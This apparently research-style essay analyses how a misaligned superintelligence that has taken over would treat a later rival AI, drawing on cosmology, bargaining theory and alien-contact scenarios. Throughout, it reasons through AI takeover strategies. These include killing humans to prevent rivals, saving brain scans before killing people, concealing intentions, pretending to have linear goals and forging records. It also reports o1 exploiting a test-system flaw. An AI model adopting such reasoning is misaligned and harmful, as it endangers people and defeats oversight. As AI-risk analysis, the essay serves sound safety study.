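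The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas are a possible counterexample, since in each case a few hundred men brought down an empire of millions. Participants in the same discussion pointed out that the Spaniards had a lot of help from local rebels and from diseases they were immune to. The Spaniards also had better technology than the empires they attacked, an advantage a late rival probably wouldn't have.

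A rival might try to make up for its late start by growing in secret, but it would have to grow slowly to avoid being noticed. If it doubled once a year while the incumbent doubled every four months, the ratio of the incumbent's size to the rival's would quadruple every year. Hiding would therefore make it harder to catch up, though it could still give the rival time to prepare an attack.

The rival might also have started earlier than the incumbent realised. If a competing laboratory was only four months behind when the incumbent took over, and its project survived in secret, the rival could start running when the incumbent was just twice its size. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter argued that a benevolent AI in charge wouldn't necessarily have to stop such a project in time, because with enough of a head start in hardware it could safely contain the new AI after its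 release. The incumbent would still have to find the rival, and a rival that had built weapons while hiding might use them as soon as it was found.

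## Why would sharing the reachable universe be costly to the AI?

The size of the reachable universe affects how much the incumbent would lose by making a deal with a late rival, but whether the incumbent's goals are linear in resources matters much more.

### How much there is to share

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that the region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives almost the same radius, 16.6 billion light years. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies astronomers could observe today are already out of reach.

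Those are upper limits, because spacecraft are slower than light. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so probes that kept up a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light could. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that probes launched at 50 per cent of light speed could reach 116 million galaxies, and those launched at 99 per cent could reach 4.13 billion. Their totals are lower than Ord's partly because they count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast the whole way and gradually lose speed as space expands.

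Launching the probes might take surprisingly little energy. In one design, 15-ton fusion rockets carry 30-gram machines that can copy themselves on arrival. If solar collectors surrounded the sun, they could gather enough energy in about six hours to send two of these rockets to every galaxy they could reach at 80 per cent of light speed. With 500-ton machines, gathering the energy would take 11,400 years. Nobody can build either kind of machine, so these are estimates of what physics seems to allow.

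The AI would also lose very little by waiting. Ord estimates that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost (Ord's estimates) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

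An incumbent that delayed spreading into space for three years while humans built a rival would lose about nine galaxies to the expansion of the universe. If it then gave the rival 5.9 per cent of the reachable universe, which is the share under Nash's rule for a rival with a 1 per cent chance of winning a war, it would lose nearly 1.2 billion galaxies. It would have to wait about 300 million years to lose that many through delay.

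These estimates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports fairly strong evidence that it is changing, based on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument combined with other measurements. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted the data with a model in which dark energy decays, and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future that could end with the universe collapsing. But the change may only be apparent. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy is constant on average. One of them would have inferred a change consistent with the real data, because matter is spread unevenly.

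If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies an AI could eventually reach. If the universe collapsed, the AI would have less time to use them. It is also unclear how much matter an AI could use, since about 98 per cent of it is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies. The total an AI could use is therefore very uncertain, but an AI with linear goals can work out what it would lose in a deal without knowing that total.

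### When twice as much is worth twice as much

Suppose the incumbent AI wants paperclips and can make the same number from every galaxy. If it gives up 5.9 per cent of the galaxies, it makes 5.9 per cent fewer paperclips. Still having almost 19 billion galaxies doesn't make that loss any smaller. If there turned out to be a thousand times as many galaxies, giving up the same share would mean losing a thousand times as many paperclips.

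The AI would still prefer this deal, which leaves it with 0.941 of the endowment, to the war in the earlier example. But it would prefer prevention to the deal as long as prevention used up less than 5.9 per cent of the endowment, which is an enormous amount of resources. It would even accept some risk to its own existence, because a plan with a 95 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is worth 0.95, slightly more than the deal.

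A linear AI could also be very patient, because delaying its expansion by a million years to take precautions would lose it only 0.02 per cent of the endowment. The delay would be worthwhile if the precautions lowered its chance of having to give up 5.9 per cent by about a third of a percentage point.

The rival could make up for its share if it had something useful to offer. Since the reachable volume depends on the cube of the probes' speed, the incumbent would recover its 5.9 per cent if the rival helped make its probes about 2 per cent faster. But an incumbent with years of research behind it would probably have little to learn from a newcomer.

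### When a millionth is worth half of everything

An AI with steeply diminishing returns would see the same deal very differently. As an illustration, suppose its utility is:

u(x) = x / (x + 0.000001)

Here x is the fraction of the endowment the AI holds. Its utility is 0.999999 if it holds everything and 0.999998 if it holds half, so giving up half lowers its utility by about one part in a million. Giving up 5.9 per cent lowers it by about one part in 16 million.

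| What the incumbent does | Loss with linear goals | Loss with these diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.000006% |
| Gives up half | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Fights a war it has a 99% chance of winning | 10.9% | 1% |
| Tosses a coin for everything | 50% | 50% |

(The losses are relative to keeping everything, and the war destroys a tenth of the endowment.)

The first millionth of the endowment gives this AI a utility of 0.5, about as much as all the rest. It would therefore accept a guaranteed millionth, or about 20,000 galaxies, instead of a coin toss for everything, whereas a linear AI would want a guaranteed half. The AI with diminishing returns would even prefer a guaranteed 0.01 per cent to a war it was 99 per cent sure of winning.

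A rival with linear goals could take advantage of this. Nash's rule would give the rival about 99 per cent of the endowment, even though the incumbent would almost certainly win a war. The incumbent would lose only about 0.01 per cent of its utility by agreeing. The incumbent would have a good reason to pretend that its goals were linear.

An AI like this loses almost nothing by sharing, but it might still prevent the rival from being built, because it would choose whichever course was least likely to leave it with nothing. It wouldn't try prevention just to save the 5.9 per cent if the attempt added more than a 1-in-16-million chance of its own destruction. But letting a second superintelligence exist is also risky, since the rival might break the deal. If the rival had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, and prevention carried no such risk, the AI would choose prevention.

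This AI is still very greedy by human standards. Its returns barely diminish until it has thousands of galaxies, so a thousand stars are worth almost exactly a thousand times as much to it as one star. If it expected never to get more than a few stars, it would behave like an AI with linear goals.

### How resource-hungry would a trained AI be?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a tiny part of its income for something it didn't care about. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford to give but has no reason to.

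This argument applies to any AI that always prefers a little more, including the one with steeply diminishing returns, so it doesn't show that twice the resources would be worth twice as much. An AI that wouldn't give away a single galaxy for nothing might give away half of them to avoid a small risk of losing everything.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies will train AIs to be relentless, because relentless AIs are the ones that solve hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was taking a computer security test in 2024 when the program it was meant to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent. But o1 had nothing more to gain once it had the answer, and an AI could be just as persistent in pursuing a goal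 that needs only one planet.

His more technical arguments are about the structure of an AI's goals. He thinks a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with extra limits on space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce the unlimited kind. He also thinks an AI that only wants "enough" might build a successor that wants as much as possible, since that successor would also get enough.

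An AI with diminishing returns to resources may be more stable than one that only wants enough. The AI that only wants enough doesn't mind whether its successor gets more, but the one with diminishing returns prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble, so it would have a reason not to build a successor that gambled.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the usual picture of a misaligned AI. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he points out that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare across the universe. Both would fill every galaxy with whatever they value most. But a misaligned AI could instead want to cure cancer, or have a strange mix of goals left over from training, and Carlsmith notes that the worry about alignment covers these cases too.

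A goal like curing cancer could still use up a lot of resources, because the AI could always use more to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. But if it is already 99.9 per cent sure, it can gain at most another 0.1 percentage points. It wouldn't risk a war for that unless the war was extremely safe.

An AI with a jumble of goals is harder to assess, because one of them might be linear in resources. One such goal would probably be enough to make the AI take any resources it could get without risk, as Yudkowsky expects. But if taking them is risky, it also matters how much weight the AI gives that goal.

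Suppose the linear goal has 1 per cent of the weight, and the other 99 per cent follows the formula above. Giving up 5.9 per cent of the endowment then lowers the AI's utility by about 0.06 per cent, while the war lowers it by about 1.1 per cent. The AI still greatly prefers the deal to the war. But to avoid the deal, it would now accept a prevention plan with up to about a 1-in-1,700 chance of destroying it, instead of 1 in 16 million. So even a small linear goal can restore much of the motive for prevention.

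### Training AIs to prefer a sure payment

Some researchers want to give AIs diminishing returns on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a coin toss for $100. If such an AI turned out to be misaligned, humans might be able to pay it not to rebel.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. Forethought compares this with an AI whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, so a rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to the AI. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay, an offer of $394 (about 10 cents a day, spread over time) is enough, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is slightly more than 0.5.

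The AI's degree of risk aversion doesn't need to be exactly right. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million to cooperate, which humans could still afford. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 if it was almost certain to get away with it, instead of cooperating for a likely but less certain $394.

Forethought acknowledges that the proposal won't work on an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. An incumbent has already won, so the proposal comes too late to stop it, but the training could still affect how it treats a later rival. Under the formula above, an AI with a few thousand dollars could gain almost nothing from the rest of the universe. It would therefore give nearly all of it away or stop the rival from being built, whichever was safer.

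Researchers have begun testing whether this kind of training works. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an AI that avoids big gambles but still accepts good bets. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained another copy, which couldn't see the description, to respond in the same way. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two bets, either of which could lose it all. The model should prefer an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 to a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000.

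The researchers tried this on two Gemma models and two Qwen models. On questions like that one, the Gemma models learned to choose almost as well as the copies that could see the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when they changed the form of the questions, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Qwen models trained directly on the original questions were correct 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For Gemma, training directly on the original questions worked at least as well.

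The training also had side effects. All four models showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, and the larger Gemma model turned down good bets when the choice was close. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that risk aversion learned from small stakes carried over only partly to astronomical ones. These measurements come from hypothetical questions put to models that own nothing, and researchers can't test the models with real stakes as large as a galaxy.

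### Local and short-term goals

An AI might also care only about what happens near it. For instance, it might want only a high reward, which could be just a number in its own computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an AI would still have a strong motive to preserve itself. Humans might shut it down if they discovered that it was tampering with its reward, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. A rival built later on Earth could shut it down too. The AI would therefore care a great deal about a nearby rival, but it could let that rival have other galaxies without giving up anything it wants.

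Carlsmith imagines a group of people who like paperclips and fill their own garages with them, but obey the law and leave everyone else's property alone. He stresses that he isn't predicting misaligned AIs will be like this. But an AI that cared only about its own territory would be well suited to a partition, since it wouldn't mind what the rival did with its share.

Short-term goals have a similar effect, because other galaxies are far away. The nearest large galaxy outside our own group is about 6 million light years away, and reaching half of the galaxies within range would take about 30 billion years even at light speed. If an AI valued each year's results 0.001 per cent less than the previous year's, it would value an achievement 6 million years from now less than a trillionth of a trillionth as much as the same achievement today. It could keep the Milky Way and give a more patient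 rival everything beyond our group of galaxies.

The incumbent might still worry that the rival would come back stronger. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group with no use for the universe might send "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone from escaping its control, because it could never catch a few fast probes once they had slipped away. If launches take as few resources as they estimate, even an AI that needed only one star could do this.

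But the expansion of the universe would give the incumbent some protection. Ord estimates that anything that leaves now and travels more than about 8.2 billion light years can never return, even at the speed of light. About seven-eighths of the reachable region lies beyond that distance. An AI that cared only about its own neighbourhood could give all of that to a rival without fearing an attack from there, provided the rival went and left nothing behind on the way.

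## What would the prospect of meeting alien superintelligences change?

An incumbent AI that stopped a later rival from being built would have no competitor on Earth, but if it spread through space, it might eventually meet a superintelligence built by another civilisation. Estimates of how likely that is differ enormously.

### How likely is a meeting?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-parameter model of "grabby" civilisations. These expand steadily in every direction, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

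One parameter, n, describes how the chance of such a civilisation appearing grows with time. If life has to get through n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has finished by time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Earth's history gives a rough value for n. If every hard step so far happened here, each step and the time left over at the end should take about an equal share of Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about 4. After some corrections, Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

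They also estimate how often grabby civilisations start by assuming that humanity has some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a fairly typical time for one to start.

They infer the third number, the speed of expansion, from the empty sky. In the model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume, and a slowly growing region would often look far larger than the full moon. Astronomers see no such regions, which suggests that expansion is fast. A region that grows at more than half the speed of light arrives fairly soon after its own light does, so few observers ever see one from outside.

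The main reason to take the model seriously is that humans seem to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and under the T^n rule advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with more time. Unless there were fewer than three hard steps and habitable planets last less than 50 billion years, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby aliens would explain why humans seem so early, because any civilisation that starts in empty space must do so before the aliens fill it.

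On these assumptions, an AI spreading from Earth would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach of Earth. The two counts rest on different definitions of a galaxy, but if both are roughly right, the AI would get at most about 0.15 per cent of what it could have reached in an empty universe.

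The incumbent would also lose more by delaying if it had an alien neighbour. Suppose that, without any delay, the two would start together, expand equally fast and meet after a billion years. Each year the incumbent waits then moves the border half a year's travel closer to its home, which loses it about 1.5 parts in a billion of its volume. If only the expansion of the universe mattered, it would lose about 1 part in 5 billion. But even a million-year wait would lose it only about 0.15 per cent, far less than giving a late rival a 5.9 per cent share.

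Hanson and colleagues say that their model is plausibly over-simplified, and the model assumes that people could recognise a region controlled by aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving obvious signs. If so, an empty sky would be good evidence against aliens who capture the light of whole galaxies, but much weaker evidence against quieter ones. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility, and say that in that case they could no longer use the sky to estimate how fast the aliens expand.

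*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that there is anyone to meet. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets where life begins, using a single best guess for each. The paper shows how this can mislead with a made-up example in which nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. If you use 0.1 for all of them, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100, and the chance that it is empty is practically zero. If you instead let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few of the factors may turn out to be tiny.

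Using their own estimates of the real uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that nobody has detected aliens raises the second figure to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which evidence they count. Most of the uncertainty is about how often life begins, a rate they think could vary by 200 orders of magnitude. These percentages describe what scientists don't know and, as Sandberg and colleagues stress, are not a new measurement.

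Both groups expect no one else in our galaxy. They differ about the rest of the universe, largely because Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's early arrival as evidence for aliens. It wouldn't be evidence if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. An incumbent could presumably narrow the range of estimates by studying how easily life begins, but it might have to decide how to deal with a late rival before it finished.

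### A rival that nobody can prevent

In the earlier example with 100 units, the incumbent did best by using 1 unit to stop the rival from being built. It can't do this to an alien AI, which will have held its own territory for millions of years by the time their frontiers meet. The incumbent can then only fight it or make a deal.

A deal with an alien also takes less from the incumbent than a deal with a late rival, whose share comes out of resources the incumbent would otherwise have had. The alien already has its own galaxies, so if both sides keep what they reached first, neither gives anything up. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders.

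The incumbent could still prevent some alien rivals from being built, because it might meet civilisations that don't yet have a superintelligence. A reader of one of Alexander's stories suggested that an AI should make peace with the AIs it meets but ruthlessly conquer any aliens who haven't built one, and compared this to companies colluding to keep new competitors out of a market. An AI with this policy would cooperate reliably with its equals and still stop humans from building a second superintelligence. So even if the incumbent were almost certain to meet aliens, it wouldn't necessarily tolerate a late rival.

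### Treating weaker rivals well

The story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), argues for a more generous policy. A newly built AI works out that it almost certainly isn't the first superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one would have an invincible advantage. It plans to build terrible weapons so that it can at least bargain over its surrender. To negotiate in advance, it simulates the oldest AI, which is also frightened. Only one AI can be the oldest, so even that one had good reason to think it wasn't when it was new.

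*The Hour I First Believed* describes two AIs agreeing that whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the weaker one's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The stronger AI could do so by merging their values or by leaving the weaker AI its own star system. They reach this agreement without exchanging messages, through what the piece calls acausal trade, in which each side bargains with an accurate model of the other.

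The simulated older AI then asks stronger AIs to spare any biological civilisation that might go on to build a superintelligence, since otherwise it might never have existed itself. The new AI objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage. The older one replies that, if it exists, it will destroy any AI that hasn't made this promise. An incumbent that accepted these terms couldn't kill humans to prevent a rival. It probably couldn't police them either, because the pact requires it to leave such civilisations completely undisturbed. The incumbent might argue that the pact no longer protects humans, since they have already built one superintelligence.

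The pact is worthwhile only to an AI that is unsure whether it is the strongest, and its value also depends on the AI's goals. Suppose two AIs each have one star system and an even chance of being the stronger. Without a pact, the stronger takes both systems, so each AI can expect one on average, the same number it would keep under the pact. An AI with linear goals, which values every additional system equally, therefore gains only what a war would have destroyed. If its utility were instead the square root of the number of systems, having no pact would be worth about 0.71 to it and the pact would be worth 1.

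The promise to spare civilisations that haven't built an AI is harder to justify. An AI considering the promise already exists, whatever it decides. Punishing an AI for conquering young civilisations could also take a lot of resources, because its conquests may have made it larger than the AI trying to punish it. The threat of punishment works only if there are stronger AIs that would carry it out and could discover what the incumbent had done on Earth hundreds of millions of years earlier. A late-arriving rival that was still alive would be good evidence of restraint, and more convincing than records, which the incumbent would have had plenty of time to forge.

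### Superrational cooperation

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a reason for restraint that doesn't rely on punishment. It starts with a thought experiment based on one by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect, without talking to each other. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. If everyone defects, they get $5 each, and if everyone cooperates, they get $38 each. Defecting pays $5 more if the others' choices are fixed, but they also learn from the letter that they all think alike, so if one of them cooperates, the others probably will too. Hofstadter calls this kind of reasoning superrationality.

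The people who benefit don't have to be able to return the favour. In a version that Oesterheld calls the donation ladder, participants stand in a long line and don't know their positions. Each can either give $5 to the next person or take $2. You can do nothing for the person before you, but they are in the same situation as you, so if you give, they have probably given to you.

Oesterheld applies this to an advanced civilisation that meets a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. If civilisations reason alike and none knows which is the most powerful, a civilisation's decision to spare weaker ones is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. By the same reasoning, an incumbent AI might tolerate a later rival in the hope that an alien AI will tolerate the incumbent.

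This works only if the decisions are linked closely enough. In the donation ladder, giving costs $2 and receiving brings $5, so giving is worthwhile only if it makes the previous person more than 40 percentage points likelier to give. A linear AI would lose as much by handing over a galaxy as it would gain by receiving one, so even with a perfect link it would only break even, unless sparing the rival also avoided some waste.

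Diminishing returns matter a lot here. The AI with steeply diminishing returns in the earlier illustration got half of all possible utility from its first millionth of the endowment. If it held everything and gave a millionth away, it would lose only about a trillionth of its utility. Even an extremely weak link between its choice and a stronger alien's would make the gift worthwhile.

Cooperation can also break down once the participants know their positions in the line. The first person can't receive money from anyone, so they have no reason to give any. The second can work this out and stops giving, then the third, and so on. Oesterheld thinks agents can avoid this by committing to a policy before they learn their positions, or by following a decision theory under which they act as if they had. He suggests that civilisations might hide from each other to avoid learning who is strongest.

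The incumbent knows that it is stronger than a newly built rival, but not how it compares with aliens it hasn't met. It may also doubt that it will ever meet a much stronger one. If every civilisation reaches the limits of technology long before it meets another, they will differ mainly in size. The incumbent would then have less to fear from aliens than the AI in Alexander's story did.

Oesterheld also argues that superrational agents can exclude those who don't reason this way. An incumbent that accepted his argument would therefore have no reason, on that argument, to cooperate with a rival that would never have cooperated with others. The incumbent would have to judge what a rival would be like before humans built it, or let them build it and find out.

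Soares is very sceptical of this idea, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to examine it closely. He gave no argument there, but said he intended to explain why at some point. In the same discussion, Christiano thought this kind of cooperation was enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares does argue against a related idea, that an AI would leave humans some stars for game-theoretic reasons, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.

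A superintelligence might also do well without reasoning this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who cooperate in this way don't necessarily gain more resources. In a comment under that post, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguished commitments that influence what others expect of you from those that influence nobody. An ordinary agent has good reason to make the first kind. If the second kind requires sacrifices, he expects agents who make such commitments to lose out. The aliens with the most territory might then be the ones who never made commitments of the second kind.

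### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be rules for how superintelligences should behave, set by the most powerful beings in existence, which he calls the cosmic host. They could be advanced alien civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or one of many, or because we may be in a simulation. His argument doesn't rely on there being aliens in the observable universe, which he thinks is arguably unlikely.

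The host could influence an AI it can't reach. Suppose the incumbent cares about paperclips everywhere, including in regions the host controls. The host might make more paperclips there if it predicts that the incumbent follows the rules here. If the incumbent can work this out, it has a selfish reason to follow them. The incumbent might also come under the host's direct control later, for instance by meeting one of the host's members.

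Bostrom's draft manuscript is mainly about what humans should do. He argues that they have reason to build an AI that respects the host's norms and cooperates with others. It is much less clear what those norms would require of an incumbent AI facing a late rival. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh competing interests, including one vote per civilisation, more votes for the powerful, and more votes for those who came earlier. An incumbent could cite either of the last two to justify keeping everything.

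For the cosmic host to protect a late rival, it would have to exist, agree on norms, include weak or unbuilt rivals among those it protects, and control something the incumbent wants. The incumbent would also have to learn all this. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions several underlying assumptions, including that aliens would want to expand and that advanced minds would think alike, and asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable.

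Bostrom expects a host to prefer new members whose goals need few resources. He says humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that valued resources linearly would consider those equally good, and so might be an unwelcome neighbour. He also suggests that misaligned AIs from different civilisations may tend to go wrong in similar ways. If they all wanted as many paperclips as possible, regardless of who made them, an incumbent and its alien neighbours would have nothing to fight over. But if each wanted a high reward for itself, they could still come into conflict despite having the same kind of goal.

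Even an incumbent persuaded by Alexander, Oesterheld or Bostrom might look for an easier way to comply. It could stop humans from building the rival and, once secure, work out what the rival would probably have wanted and devote a few galaxies to that. The pact in Alexander's story protects the civilisation itself, so this would break it. But it might satisfy a rule that only required the strong to give some weight to the values of the weak, and the incumbent would avoid the danger of having a second superintelligence nearby.

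### Keeping the territory whole

The prospect of meeting aliens could also make the incumbent less willing to share. If its border with an alien AI depends on their relative strength, anything it gives to a later rival might leave it weaker when it meets the alien AI.

Suppose the incumbent and an alien AI each have 100 units, a war would destroy a tenth of everything, and they divide the total by Nash's rule. With equal strength, each keeps 100. Now suppose the incumbent has already given 10 units to a late rival, which stays out of the dispute. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its strength, the incumbent ends up with about 90, so it loses only what it gave away. If the chance is proportional to the square of its strength, so that a small advantage counts for more, the incumbent ends up with about 86, which means that giving away 10 units leaves it about 14 worse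 off.

The incumbent could avoid the extra loss if the rival helped to defend their territory, since together they would still have 100 units. But the rival might side with the alien. The incumbent would then have 90 units against 110, and if chances depend on the square of strength, its share would fall to about 82. A merger would remove this risk because the rival would no longer exist separately.

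These figures are illustrative, and how much strength matters would depend on the weapons. A reader of Alexander's story compared three cases. If the weaker AI could destroy its own star systems and 99 per cent of the stronger one's, they would probably split everything evenly. If it could destroy only its own systems, the stronger AI could probably extort some of them. If neither could destroy resources quickly, the weaker AI could only use what it had until the stronger one took it. In that last case, the incumbent has the most reason to keep its territory undivided. Another reader expected attacking to remain easier than defending, since even humans can build missiles with hydrogen bombs. If that is right, giving a late rival a modest share would barely weaken the incumbent's position.

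Distance also weakens the case for keeping everything. A region that expands at half the speed of light for a billion years has a radius of about 500 million light years, and anything sent from the centre at that speed would need another billion years to reach the border. The incumbent could therefore give galaxies near Earth to the rival without losing much that it could use in a sudden border war. Sharing would not slow the frontier either, as long as both AIs' probes set out at the same time and travelled equally fast.

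### Selling brain scans to aliens

In his reply to Christiano, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save the states of people's brains and sell them to aliens. He added that people who ask why an AI would kill everyone usually want to know why it wouldn't just leave humans alone or trade with them, and aren't thinking of this scenario.

Another participant asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, and suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so a few might be interested in humans even if most aren't. A small offer from them would be enough, because storing the scans would take a negligible part of a galaxy's resources. But the AI might have to wait hundreds of millions of years for a buyer, and the buyer would need some way to tell real scans from invented ones.

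A stored brain scan can't build a rival AI, so the AI could sell scans and still prevent rivals from being built. If it hopes to sell them, it has a reason to record people's brains before killing them. It would have a reason to keep people alive only if buyers paid more for living humans, or refused to trade with an AI that had killed its makers.

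## Would a deal between AIs leave anything for humans?

If an incumbent and a late rival merged or divided the resources of the reachable universe, humans would get a share only if one of the AIs wanted them to have it, or if leaving them out would make the AIs worse off. An aligned rival, meaning one that wants what humans want, would bargain for them. Two AIs that were indifferent to humans would have little reason to leave them anything.

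### Two AIs that don't care about people

Some people hope that a world of many AIs would have property rights, and that these would protect humans too. Other AIs might see an AI that robbed humans as a thief and refuse to deal with it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that if you saw a farmer take eggs from his hens, you wouldn't conclude that he would steal from you. In the same way, an AI could respect other AIs' property but never ours without contradicting itself.

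The AIs would also have a lot to gain from leaving humans out. Suppose everything within reach is worth 100, and on paper humans own 90 and two AIs own 5 each. If the AIs respect only each other's claims, they can split the humans' share and have 50 each instead of 5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey them. You can predict that the arrangement won't last, even if you can't predict when the revolution will come.

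Humans might still get something by threatening to do damage, just as a rival that was certain to lose a war could. But an AI won't give humans more than it would take to protect itself from them, which Christiano guessed is much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the reachable stars is still at least a billion stars, far more than people need to survive. However, the AI might protect itself by killing people instead of giving them anything.

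A participant in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* compares the AIs to colonial powers. European states fought each other constantly, as did rival members of the conquistadors' own expeditions, yet those states divided most of Africa and much of Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. The treaties that kept the peace among Europeans did not protect African countries. The participant expects several AIs to quarrel and eventually settle, but thinks that to humans they might as well be a single AI.

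The comparison may even be too hopeful, because colonisers usually wanted local people as workers and taxpayers, and an AI with robots wouldn't. Colonisers also wanted local allies when they fought each other. An AI at war with another AI might find humans useful too, but it would no longer need them once the two made peace.

Another participant replied that humans can trade with AIs too, especially if the AIs have brain-like designs or values, or if people have their own AI tools or enhanced intelligence. It also isn't clear why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, since coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons. Someone in the online discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* similarly argues that AIs would compromise with humans, because many social scientists think war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for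 rational, well-informed parties.

The reply is right that two superintelligences might fail to agree, since they could still hide their strength, race to make commitments or strike first. But this doesn't mean either would do better by dealing with humans. War is wasteful for an AI only to the extent that its opponent can hurt it, and humans could do far less damage than a second superintelligence. Humans also couldn't punish an AI for breaking its word, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*.

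### A rival that cares about people

Humans would be much better off if the rival were aligned with them. They wouldn't have to judge the design of a joint successor themselves, because the rival could do it for them. If the successor combined the two AIs' goals, it would also partly share human goals.

In the earlier example with linear goals, an incumbent that was 99 per cent sure of winning a war gave the rival 5.9 per cent of everything. If that incumbent wants paperclips, the two AIs could carry out the deal by building a successor that maximises P^0.941 × H^0.059, where P is the resources that go into paperclips and H is the resources that go to whatever humans want. Humanity's share equals the rival's weight in the merger, so the successor would devote 5.9 per cent of everything to humans, or nearly 1.2 billion galaxies.

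Letting the rival exist loses a paperclip-maximising incumbent 5.9 per cent whether or not the rival is aligned, because the rival's share would contain no paperclips either way. Humans gain only if the rival is aligned. If they had a 10 per cent chance of aligning the second AI after failing with the first, their expected share would be 0.59 per cent.

Human goals may not be linear, though. Suppose the aligned rival's returns diminish as steeply as in the earlier illustration. Under Nash's rule, it would settle for 0.033 per cent, because ending up with nothing would be far worse for it than getting a small share. That share is about 6.6 million galaxies, and it gives humans 99.7 per cent of the value they would get from owning everything. The incumbent loses about 1/180 of what it would lose to a rival with linear goals. Even so, it would do better to stop the rival from being built if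 that meant giving up less than the value of 6.6 million galaxies. Soares has said he is quite uncertain whether human values, after careful reflection, would have diminishing returns on a cosmic scale.

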